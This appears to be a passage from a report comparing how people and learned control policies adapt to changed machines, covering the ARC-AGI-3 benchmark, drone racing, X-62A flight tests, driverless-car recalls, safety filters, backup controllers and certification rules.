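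The policy did all this without adapting. It always receives the positions of the next two gates, and the drone never changes, so there is no hidden property to infer. Giving the network a memory lowered its combined score for speed and reliability by 13%. Flying a new track well therefore demonstrates a different ability from coping with a new drone, for both human pilots and policies.

### Games with unknown rules

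ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing how fast an operator learns an unfamiliar system. It is a collection of small computer games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but is not told what these actions do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, so that neither people nor models can practise on them.

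If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)² on that level, up to a limit slightly above 1. A model that uses twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 0.25. A failed level scores zero, and later levels count for more.

The Foundation set the baseline by paying members of the public to come to a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once. A game could go into the benchmark if at least two of them finished every level, and otherwise the designers revised it. The statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two in ten people finished each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. The baseline h is the median among the people who completed the level, so those who failed don't affect it. A typical participant, scored by the same formula, would probably get well below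 100%.

The models improved quickly. The table gives scores on private games, except for the July entry, for which the set of games is not stated.

| 2026 | Model | What it kept between actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | its last reply | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | standard test conditions | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard test conditions | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | notes that it chose to keep | 62.7% |
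| September | GPT-6 Astra | its earlier reasoning, condensed when long | 99.9% |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the July score from The Decoder, and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) adds that this model, too, needed the setup that preserves earlier reasoning. In the separate competition for open-source systems that run offline, the winner scored 72.56%.

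With its reasoning preserved and its effort at the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after models began to win. In games like these, a machine now learns an unfamiliar system from less interaction than people need.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning from one action to the next and condense old material. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison between models fair. That is a good reason to use the standard setup when comparing models, but preserved reasoning seems the more natural condition for a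 comparison with people, because a person remembers why they just pressed a key. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

Some extra software gives the model much more than memory. Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build helper programs around a few of the public games, then tested the programs on other games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a helper program. On another game, it scored 0% with and without one. The programs contained what their designers had learned about particular games, so some of the prior experience in that test came from people.

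The games also leave out most of what makes control dangerous. Nothing moves until the player acts, so a model can think about each action for as long as its budget allows. A real machine keeps moving while the model thinks, so errors can grow. ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic rules and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Thinking was also expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while human participants cost about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each success.

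For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked 64 people to think aloud while playing the public games, then compared their 144 successful runs with published records of language models. People drew on familiar things in 26% of successful runs and the models in 22%. One player, for example, took an object for a teleport pipe from a Mario game, then gave up the idea. Both people and models sometimes worked out a rule before seeing it in action, the models somewhat more often. So the general models of 2026 can no longer be treated like the 2018 agent, which started with no prior knowledge. They bring a vast amount of it to a new game, as a driver does to a new car.

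The largest difference was in precision. Half of the human runs contained rough descriptions such as "it follows me", which left out the exact timing or distance, compared with only 14% of the models' runs. People corrected 11 of the 15 wrong beliefs that Liu and colleagues could identify, and the models corrected 451 of 593. These rates are similar, and the models' totals are larger mostly because they write down much more. All the human runs were successful, so they can't show how people get stuck.

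### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of adaptation starts with an operator, human or machine, that already controls one system well. The experimenter changes the system without warning, in the same way for every operator, and records how each responds. The tracking experiments of the 1960s worked this way, and researchers could easily add a learned policy to them.

Both operators should get the same information through the same interface. Delays matter too, because a person who sees the error 0.2 seconds late faces a harder problem than a policy that sees it at once. Experimenters should delay the policy's signals to match if they want to know which operator learns better, since unequal delays spoil that comparison. When the question is which operator should fly the aircraft, they should leave the difference in, because a quick reaction is a real advantage. Reporting both results,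 as ARC Prize does for memory, takes little extra work.

People and policies can't have equal prior experience, but researchers can report what each had. For a policy, this includes the range of systems in training, the amount of practice on each and any recordings from the test machine. For people, it includes their hours on similar systems and whether they expected a change. People are hard to surprise more than once because they start watching for another failure after the first, whereas an experimenter can clear a policy's memory and repeat the test a thousand times. A proper comparison therefore needs many people with one or two runs each.

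The result should include at least four separate measures:

- The time to regain control runs from the change until the error has returned to the level that a practised operator achieves on the new system, and stays there.
- The loss during adjustment is the extra error in a fixed period H after the change. If e(t) is the error and ē is the practised operator's average, it equals ∫(|e(t)| − ē)dt from 0 to H.
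- The rate of catastrophic failure is the share of all runs in which the error passes a limit that would mean a crash.
- Retention is how well the operator performs when the old system returns without warning, compared with before the change.

A single measure can rank the operators wrongly. Suppose one operator regains control in one second in half of its runs and crashes in the others, while another always takes four seconds and never crashes. Averaging recovery time over only the successful runs makes the first look four times as good. Time and loss can also produce different rankings, because one violent correction may restore control sooner than a gentle one but with a much larger error along the way.

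Retention matters because many changes are temporary. A lorry unloads and loads again, and ice gives way to dry road. An operator who has adjusted to a weaker response by giving stronger commands will overshoot if those commands continue after the old response returns.

None of the comparisons described above meets all these conditions.

| Study | Interface | Change during use | Failures | Return to the old system |
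|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey and colleagues | Same screen and actions | No, new players for each version | Counted deaths | No |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Same type of drone, unequal sensors and delays | No | Counted collisions in Swift's losses | No |
| Green and colleagues | No human pilots | No, a new track for each run | Counted unfinished laps | No |
| ARC Prize | Same grids and actions, different memory and time to think | Yes, new rules in later levels | Baseline leaves out people who failed | No |

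ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to a direct comparison of human and machine learning, and the drone races come closest to a direct comparison on real machines. Earlier work measured other things. Tohidi and Yildiz gave a model pilot and human participants the same sudden changes to test how well the model imitates people, not which of them controls better. NASA used its NF-15B flights to measure what a neural network added to a pilot's performance. For a machine that will always carry a pilot, that is more useful than knowing whether the pilot or the network would do better alone.

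The claim that people adjust to changed machines better than policies do rests on separate bodies of research that measured different things. It was clearly true of a policy that crashed when someone added a gate. Nobody knows whether it is true of RAPTOR, which took over a moving quadrotor in mid-air and steadied it, because no one has given a pilot the same unfamiliar quadrotor with as little warning.

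### When the average person is the wrong standard

Even a fair comparison would only show which operator did better. In many safety-critical uses, the average person is too low a standard. For an airline, the relevant human standard is a trained crew that practises emergencies in a simulator, and even experienced pilots need a separate rating for each type of large aircraft. Matching the average driver is also a low standard for a driving policy, because that average includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

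Copies of one policy can also fail together. Suppose that 1,000 drivers meet the first ice of the winter and each has an independent 1% chance of crashing. About ten will crash, and the number will almost never exceed 30. Now suppose that 1,000 cars share a policy that has a 1% chance of being unable to handle this kind of ice at all. The expected number of crashes is still ten, so a comparison of averages would show no difference, but there is now a 1% chance that all 1,000 cars crash on the same morning.

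For other machines, human performance hardly matters as a benchmark. Nobody can balance a quadrotor by setting the speed of four motors a hundred times a second, so even the champions in the races commanded thrust and rotation rates and left the motors to a computer. A policy that only matched the pilots in the DC-10 simulator would not be safe enough for passengers, because those pilots could not land reliably without hydraulics. The important measure for NASA's later system on the MD-11 was whether it touched down gently on the runway.

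A warehouse robot that meets a load outside its training range can usually stop and wait, and a drone may already have a fixed-gain controller that flies it slowly but safely. In those cases, the realistic alternative to a new adaptive policy is stopping or using the old controller, and the policy has to outperform that alternative even if it already adjusts faster than any human operator would.

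## Evidence and safeguards for safety-critical use, up to 2026

Whether a new policy is safer than stopping the machine or keeping the old controller depends on how often the policy fails, and a short run of successes leaves that very uncertain. Suppose that a policy works on ten new systems out of ten. If it fails on a share p of all such systems, and the ten are independent random draws, the chance of ten successes is (1 − p)¹⁰. This chance drops to 5% when

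p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A policy that succeeds on all ten systems tested could still fail on one system in four, at 95% confidence. Lowering this upper limit on the failure rate to 1% at the same confidence takes 299 systems without a failure. Repeating trials on the same ten systems doesn't lower this limit, because 1,000 flights on ten aircraft still sample only ten aircraft.

A similar calculation applies to failures that can happen at any time during use. If the failure rate is a constant λ per hour, the chance of no failure in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So after n hours without a failure, we can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3/n per hour. US and European rules for airliners require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which official guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing that by testing alone would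 take three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years, and any significant change to the software could mean starting the test again.

These figures also assume random sampling, which is rare in research. Laboratories mostly test machines they own and that their software supports. RAPTOR's ten quadrotors, for example, were not a random sample of the quadrotors in use.

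Even a well-measured failure rate applies only to the mix of conditions it was measured in. Suppose a driving policy fails on 20% of trips with freezing rain and on no others. In a city where one trip in 10,000 has freezing rain, it fails once in 50,000 trips. In a city where one trip in 50 does, the same policy fails once in 250 trips, which is 200 times as often.

Engineers support a safety-critical system with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The argument draws on test results and on analysis of possible failures and their consequences, so an average success rate provides only a small part of what it needs.

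### What regulators approve

Regulators approve conventional flight software largely by checking that developers have traced each part of the code to a written requirement and tested it against that requirement. A neural network has no parts that can be traced this way, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to rely on a declared operational domain, the set of conditions in which the system may be used. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a private blog's summary of EASA's latest guidance, the domain substitutes for traceability. The developer can't show which rule produced an output, but can show that the output occurred under conditions that the tests covered.

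In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) recommends asking applicants where the domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions. It also recommends asking how the operator will detect declining performance or unexpected behaviour after approval. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that developers have little guidance on how to define the domain and proposes a method. For a control policy, the definition would need limits on properties such as mass, actuator speed and signal delay, as well as on weather and altitude.

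Modifying a machine can take it outside its approved domain. Under US aviation rules, a design change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major and needs its own approval, and a sufficiently extensive one needs a new type certificate. Retraining a flight-control policy would probably count as major, even if the aircraft itself stayed the same.

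Rules written specifically for learned systems are at an early stage. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, including those built by supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviación al Día, 2025). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them as of September (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular kinds of aviation. Reinforcement learning, which produced most of the policies described in earlier sections, entered EASA's non-binding guidance only in June 2026, in a draft that also covers systems operating without a person present (EASA, 2026).

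In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. This distinction is useful but doesn't settle how to treat a policy that adapts through memory while its weights stay fixed. Testers of such a policy would have to cover sequences of events as well as single situations. In June 2026 the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, agreed to review certification and flight-deck automation together (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

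EASA's draft also allows for what mefby calls shadow operations, in which a system runs alongside the existing one to collect experience without controlling anything. This is a safe way to find gross errors, but the recordings may never show that a control policy would slowly drift off course, because its commands aren't carried out.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that computers can fly it and change how it handles. In December 2022, four teams uploaded learned or partly learned controllers to it and flew them against simulated opponents, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A safety pilot could take over at any time. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results.

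Flights against a crewed F-16 followed in 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during these mock dogfights. Over 21 test flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

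Shield AI, one of the developers, reports in *Autonomy for the World* that its controller closed in on the other aircraft too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. The controller had learned this tactic in simulation, where it worked. It took experienced pilots to recognize the problem, and they suggested limiting the closing speed according to the distance. Engineers added this limit to the training, and later flights were more precise and safer.

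Before flight, Shield AI required its controller to win more than 90% of offensive engagements and lose fewer than 10% of defensive ones. These standards are for combat performance and would be very lax for safety. For safety, the team tested the software in simulation and then on the aircraft's hardware before each stage of flight, and the crews were to break off engagements below 10,000 feet or within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

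Even if all 21 flights had used identical software and none had needed an intervention, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 13% per flight. Because the software kept changing, the flights don't support even that figure for the final version. They are stronger evidence for the safety of the test procedure than for the safety of the policy. Development has since become faster. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) quotes Lockheed Martin as saying it tests updates within hours, which helps engineers correct errors but leaves less flight experience with each version.

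*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the X-62A tests did not involve real-world sensors or uncooperative opponents. The tests also provide little evidence about unfamiliar aircraft. The X-62A can imitate other aircraft, including the MQ-20 drone, but according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), it flew as an F-16 in the December 2022 tests. Changing the imitated aircraft during a flight, with a safety pilot aboard, would be a much more direct test of adaptation.

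Smaller projects show that an ordinary interface problem can interfere with a learned controller. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy trained on 40 to 50 position updates a second. In early flights it received only 10 to 20 and had difficulty keeping a moving target in view. In later flights against a stationary virtual target, it sometimes flew through the target and then turned violently to find it again. The simulated flights had ended at the target, so training hadn't covered what to do afterwards.

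### Driverless cars in new cities

Driverless cars provide far more experience than fighter aircraft. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a person at the wheel. The company reported 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers on the same roads. This is strong evidence about average safety in the cities where the cars operated, but weaker evidence about new cities. Deaths are also too rare for quick conclusions. Human driving in the United States results in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe would take about 250 million miles without a death.

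When Waymo enters a new city, human specialists first drive the cars, and the company compares the software's performance there with its performance elsewhere before removing the specialists. A new vehicle model can be a larger change than a new city. The sensor system that Waymo announced in August 2024 for its next vehicles has 13 cameras and four lidars, compared with 29 cameras and five lidars on its Jaguars. The braking and steering differ too, so both the software's interface with the vehicle and the vehicle's dynamics change.

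Software that has driven millions of miles can still fail in unfamiliar situations. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, with the pickup angled across two lanes. A Waymo car mispredicted where the pickup would go and hit it. A few minutes later, another Waymo car made the same mistake, because it used the same policy, and hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, but the company later recalled the software in 444 cars.

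In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because the cars could pass stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, where Waymo had begun public rides that March, had reported 19 violations, some after an initial software fix. It isn't clear that moving to Austin caused the problem, but operating there revealed it. The recall also covered the company's cars in other cities.

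US car makers don't need federal approval before they release driving software. They certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. California also requires driverless services to have a permit that specifies where and in what conditions the cars may drive. A recall can correct an entire fleet quickly because the cars share their software, but it comes after something has gone wrong.

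### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A machine could avoid some of these failures by recognising that it has left the conditions its policy can handle. One method checks whether the machine still responds as expected:

1. Predict the next observation from the present one and the command.
2. Subtract the prediction from the sensor reading and divide by the usual scatter. Call the result r.
3. Add up evidence over time with S ← max(0, S + |r| − c), where the allowance c is larger than the usual size of r.
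4. Raise an alarm when S exceeds a chosen limit.

In the one-variable loop, suppose the usual scatter is 0.1 and b rises from 1 to 1.5. A command of 1 now changes the error by 0.5 more than predicted, so r is about 5. With c = 2 and a limit of 12, the alarm goes off after about four such steps. But a command of 0.1 adds only 0.05 to the predicted change, which is half the usual scatter. A car on a straight road may therefore show no sign that its steering has changed. A deliberate test command could reveal the change, though the test is itself dangerous.

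Waiting for several steps reduces false alarms. If the alarm instead went off whenever a single r exceeded 4, and the scatter followed a normal distribution, false alarms would occur about once in 16,000 steps, or 23 times an hour at 100 steps a second. Raising the limit to 6 would reduce them to about one every 1,400 hours, but a single discrepancy of 5 would then go unnoticed. Real disturbances such as gusts last for many steps, so false alarms are likely to be more common than calculated here.

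Another kind of monitor checks whether the observations resemble the training data. It can raise an alarm before the machine responds badly, for example when fog appears in the camera image. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, note that even small changes in the data can greatly affect a learned system. However, this kind of monitor can raise false alarms and miss real dangers. A brightly painted road may be safe but look unlike anything in training, while black ice looks like an ordinary wet road. A machine needs both kinds of monitor and enough time to act on the alarm.

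### Filtering unsafe commands

A safety filter sits between the policy and the machine. It lets most commands through and alters those that would make an accident unavoidable. Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which is zero or positive in the states that the designer has chosen as safe and negative elsewhere. For a machine that moves in steps, the barrier condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α)·h(present state), with 0 < α ≤ 1

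The value of h may shrink by at most a fraction α per step. If it starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. In continuous time, for a system dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u, the corresponding condition is

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)·u) ≥ −α·h(x)

where α may now be any positive number. At each step, the filter

1. takes the policy's command;
2. uses a model to predict how the command would change h;
3. sends the command on if the condition holds;
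4. otherwise finds the closest command for which it does.

The designer must also choose the safe set so that an acceptable command always exists. A car travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second from one metre away hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the collision, so the set must exclude states like that.

In the one-variable loop, suppose the edge of the road is at an error of 10, so h = 10 − e. A command u changes h to h + b·u, and the condition becomes

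b·u ≥ −α·h

If the vehicle is 4 units from the edge, with α = 0.5 and b = 1, the filter allows commands down to −2. If the policy commands −3, which would leave the vehicle 1 unit from the edge, the filter changes the command to −2 and the vehicle stops 2 units from the edge.

Now suppose b has risen to 3 but the filter's model still has b = 1. The same command of −2 moves the vehicle by 6, so it ends up 2 beyond the edge. The filter's calculation is correct only for a vehicle with b = 1. A change in the sign of b is worse. With b = −1, the filter approves a command of +5 because its model predicts a move away from the edge, but the vehicle ends up 1 beyond it. Since h is now −1, the filter requires a command of at least 0.5 to bring the vehicle back, which pushes it further out.

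A filter can guard against uncertainty in b by satisfying the condition for every value in a range. If b may be anywhere from 1 to 3, the lowest allowed command is −0.67, and the vehicle stays on the road throughout the range. But the policy can then use less of the road when b is really 1. If b might have either sign and a side wind is pushing the vehicle over the edge, there may be no command that is safe for every possible value.

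### A filter on a fighter aircraft

The X-62A has also carried a safety filter, called Guardrails. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five flights in September 2024 in which the filter supervised human pilots who deliberately tried to break its limits. At every moment, it used a model of the aircraft to predict what would happen if it began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180° turn. It then calculated h as the smallest safety margin over the predicted turn, also counting whether the aircraft would complete it. The command was a blend:

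u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h))

λ is near zero far from any limit, where the pilot has control, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. The constant β sets how abruptly control passes between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre.

In all 14 test scenarios, the aircraft never crossed the minimum altitude, the ceiling or a virtual fence when the test included those limits. During a ten-minute test, a pilot repeatedly tried and failed to break several limits. But the aircraft exceeded its acceleration limits by fractions of a g. The filter's model treated the response to an acceleration command as a simple lag, and the real response overshot. Singletary and colleagues say that a better model or an extra margin would remove these violations.

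That aircraft was undamaged and thoroughly studied. After damage, the model's errors could be much larger, and the aircraft might not be able to complete the backup turn. The flights also used human pilots, so they don't show how the filter would interact with a learned policy that keeps adjusting its commands in response to the filter's changes.

A filter can be learned without writing down a model. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on experience in a racing simulator to estimate how safe each command would be in each state. In a study with 83 people, the resulting filter made their driving safer without reducing their sense of control. Learning from experience avoids errors in hand-written equations, but the network still encodes how the training car responds, so its estimates can become wrong if the brakes wear out, just as an equation's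 can.

### Filters that carry their uncertainty

An adaptive filter updates its model while the machine runs and widens its safety margin when the model is uncertain. Suppose that an unknown wind pushes the vehicle d closer to the edge at each step. If the filter estimates the mean of d as m and its standard deviation as σ, a simple cautious condition is

b·u ≥ m + 3σ − α·h

As before, let b = 1, α = 0.5 and h = 4. At first the estimate might be m = 1 with σ = 1, so the filter requires a command of at least 2, which steers away from the edge. After more data, σ might fall to 0.2. The minimum command then drops to −0.4, which restores most of the policy's range of commands.

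*Bayesian Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Safety Critical Systems* (Fan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) presents a more general method, tested on a one-fifth-scale car as a step towards faster Mars rovers. A Gaussian process or Bayesian neural network learns how the car's motion differs from the model and how uncertain that correction is. The controller then chooses commands that satisfy a barrier condition that includes this uncertainty. A proof shows that the car stays in the safe set with probability 1, even when the learned model changes during the drive.

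This guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The effect of the commands, g(x), must be known and invertible, so the proof doesn't cover reversed controls. The learned uncertainty must also capture all the remaining error, which is hardest to ensure in unfamiliar conditions, where a neural network may make wrong predictions with high confidence. The method handles an unknown slope or rough ground better than a fixed filter, but someone still has to decide which parts of the machine to treat as known.

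### Switching to a simpler controller

When the policy can no longer be trusted, a simpler controller can take over. Engineers know this arrangement as a simplex architecture. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, engineers design a backup controller and calculate its recovery region, the states from which it can bring the machine to safety.
2. During use, a monitor predicts where the machine could be by the time a switch takes effect.
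3. If that might be outside the recovery region, the monitor switches to the backup immediately.
4. The policy gets control back only after the machine has been well inside the region for some time, so that the two controllers don't keep alternating.

The backup can be slow or uncomfortable as long as engineers can analyse it thoroughly. Its recovery region also depends on the context. A car at 20 metres per second needs about 25 metres to stop on dry road and 200 on ice, as calculated in the first section. If a monitor triggers emergency braking 30 metres from an obstacle, the car will stop in time on dry road but not on ice. When friction is uncertain, the monitor must switch to the backup early enough for the worst surface allowed. Ullrich and colleagues observe that replacing an AI with a traditional system at a safety threshold works in many applications but restricts what the AI can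 do.

A backup makes it easier to argue that a system's failure rate is very low. If the policy fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor and backup miss one failure in 100,000, their combined rate is one in a billion hours. Testers could demonstrate each rate separately with tens or hundreds of thousands of hours or trials. But multiplying the rates is correct only if the failures are independent. If 1% of the policy's failures come from a faulty sensor that also disables the monitor, the combined rate is at least one in a million hours, a thousand times higher. The backup should therefore share as few sensors, assumptions and software components with the policy as possible.

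A wrong backup action can itself cause harm. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and followed its usual procedure of pulling over, which is sensible after many crashes but in this one dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company recalled the software in 950 cars.

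### Handing over to a person

Many systems use a person as the backup, but people need time to understand what is happening. In a driving simulator, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. UN rules for automated lane-keeping systems normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop itself. A car at 130 km/h travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

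These times are far longer than the two or three seconds people took to adapt to a changed system in the tracking experiments of the 1960s. Those participants were already watching the display and holding the stick. A driver who has been reading a message has to look up, work out where the car is going and put their hands on the wheel before they can begin to adapt.

Automation can also hide a growing problem until the crew takes over. In February 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost thrust at 41,000 feet. The autopilot kept the wings roughly level by using more and more of its control range. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. An adaptive controller could hide damage even more effectively, so it should show the crew how much control effort it is using, as in the display of remaining actuator range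 that Eraslan and colleagues proposed. The X-15 accident showed that a crew can't rely on remembering to switch such a controller off in an emergency.

People who mostly monitor a machine get less practice at controlling it. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' basic control skills were largely intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Those tasks matter when automation disconnects. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people aboard. French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude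 with unreliable airspeed readings.

Regular practice can preserve some of these skills, but practising on a machine that works normally doesn't prepare someone for every fault. EASA accepts that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and asks whether the person can realistically perform their role in abnormal conditions.

Another problem with remote supervision is that a team large enough for normal days can be far too small when one event affects many machines at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. They crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit lights that day, but the surge of requests delayed the replies, and some cars blocked the road while they waited.

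### Approve each system or a family?

Engineers and regulators could approve a transferable policy separately for each machine model, or once for a defined family of machines. Separate approval has the advantage that the evidence concerns the machine people will use. A wiring error, an extra delay or a flexible frame can make a policy fail on one machine even if it works on every similar one. As the 737 MAX showed, treating a new model as closely related to an old one can also hide an important difference.

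Supporters of approving a policy for a whole family of machines can reply that no approval covers just one machine. Aircraft of the same type differ slightly, carry different loads and wear over time, so regulators already approve them for ranges of weight and balance. Testing a policy on many machines can also reveal that it depends on a hidden property, which years of testing on one machine would miss. And if every small drone or warehouse robot needed its own full approval, operators might keep less capable controllers that are no safer.

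Medical regulation offers a partial model. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes to an AI-enabled device along with the device. The manufacturer specifies what it may change and how it will test each change, and it doesn't need a new application for changes that follow the plan. This works best when the manufacturer can list the changes in advance and check each one before patients depend on it.

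A family of machines would need similarly strict limits. For a policy that depends on 11 properties, there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations of their lowest and highest values. Engineers could simulate all of them, test a smaller selection on real machines, and include delays and partial failures. The tests should also cover intermediate values, because a policy that is safe at the extremes may not be safe between them. Every new machine would need a short check of its wiring, sensor signs, delays and response before use. A monitor would have to detect when damage or weather takes a running machine outside the family's limits.

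Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone can measure whether a machine belongs to the family, and on whether leaving the family is survivable. Family approval with a check on each machine seems reasonable for a warehouse robot that can stop within half a metre. A passenger aircraft can't stop in the air, and a sample of similar aircraft can't supply nearly enough evidence to show a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Separate approval is safer for aircraft, but the controller still has to be tested across a family, because it must cope even if the aircraft loses part of its tail and no longer matches the one the regulator approved.
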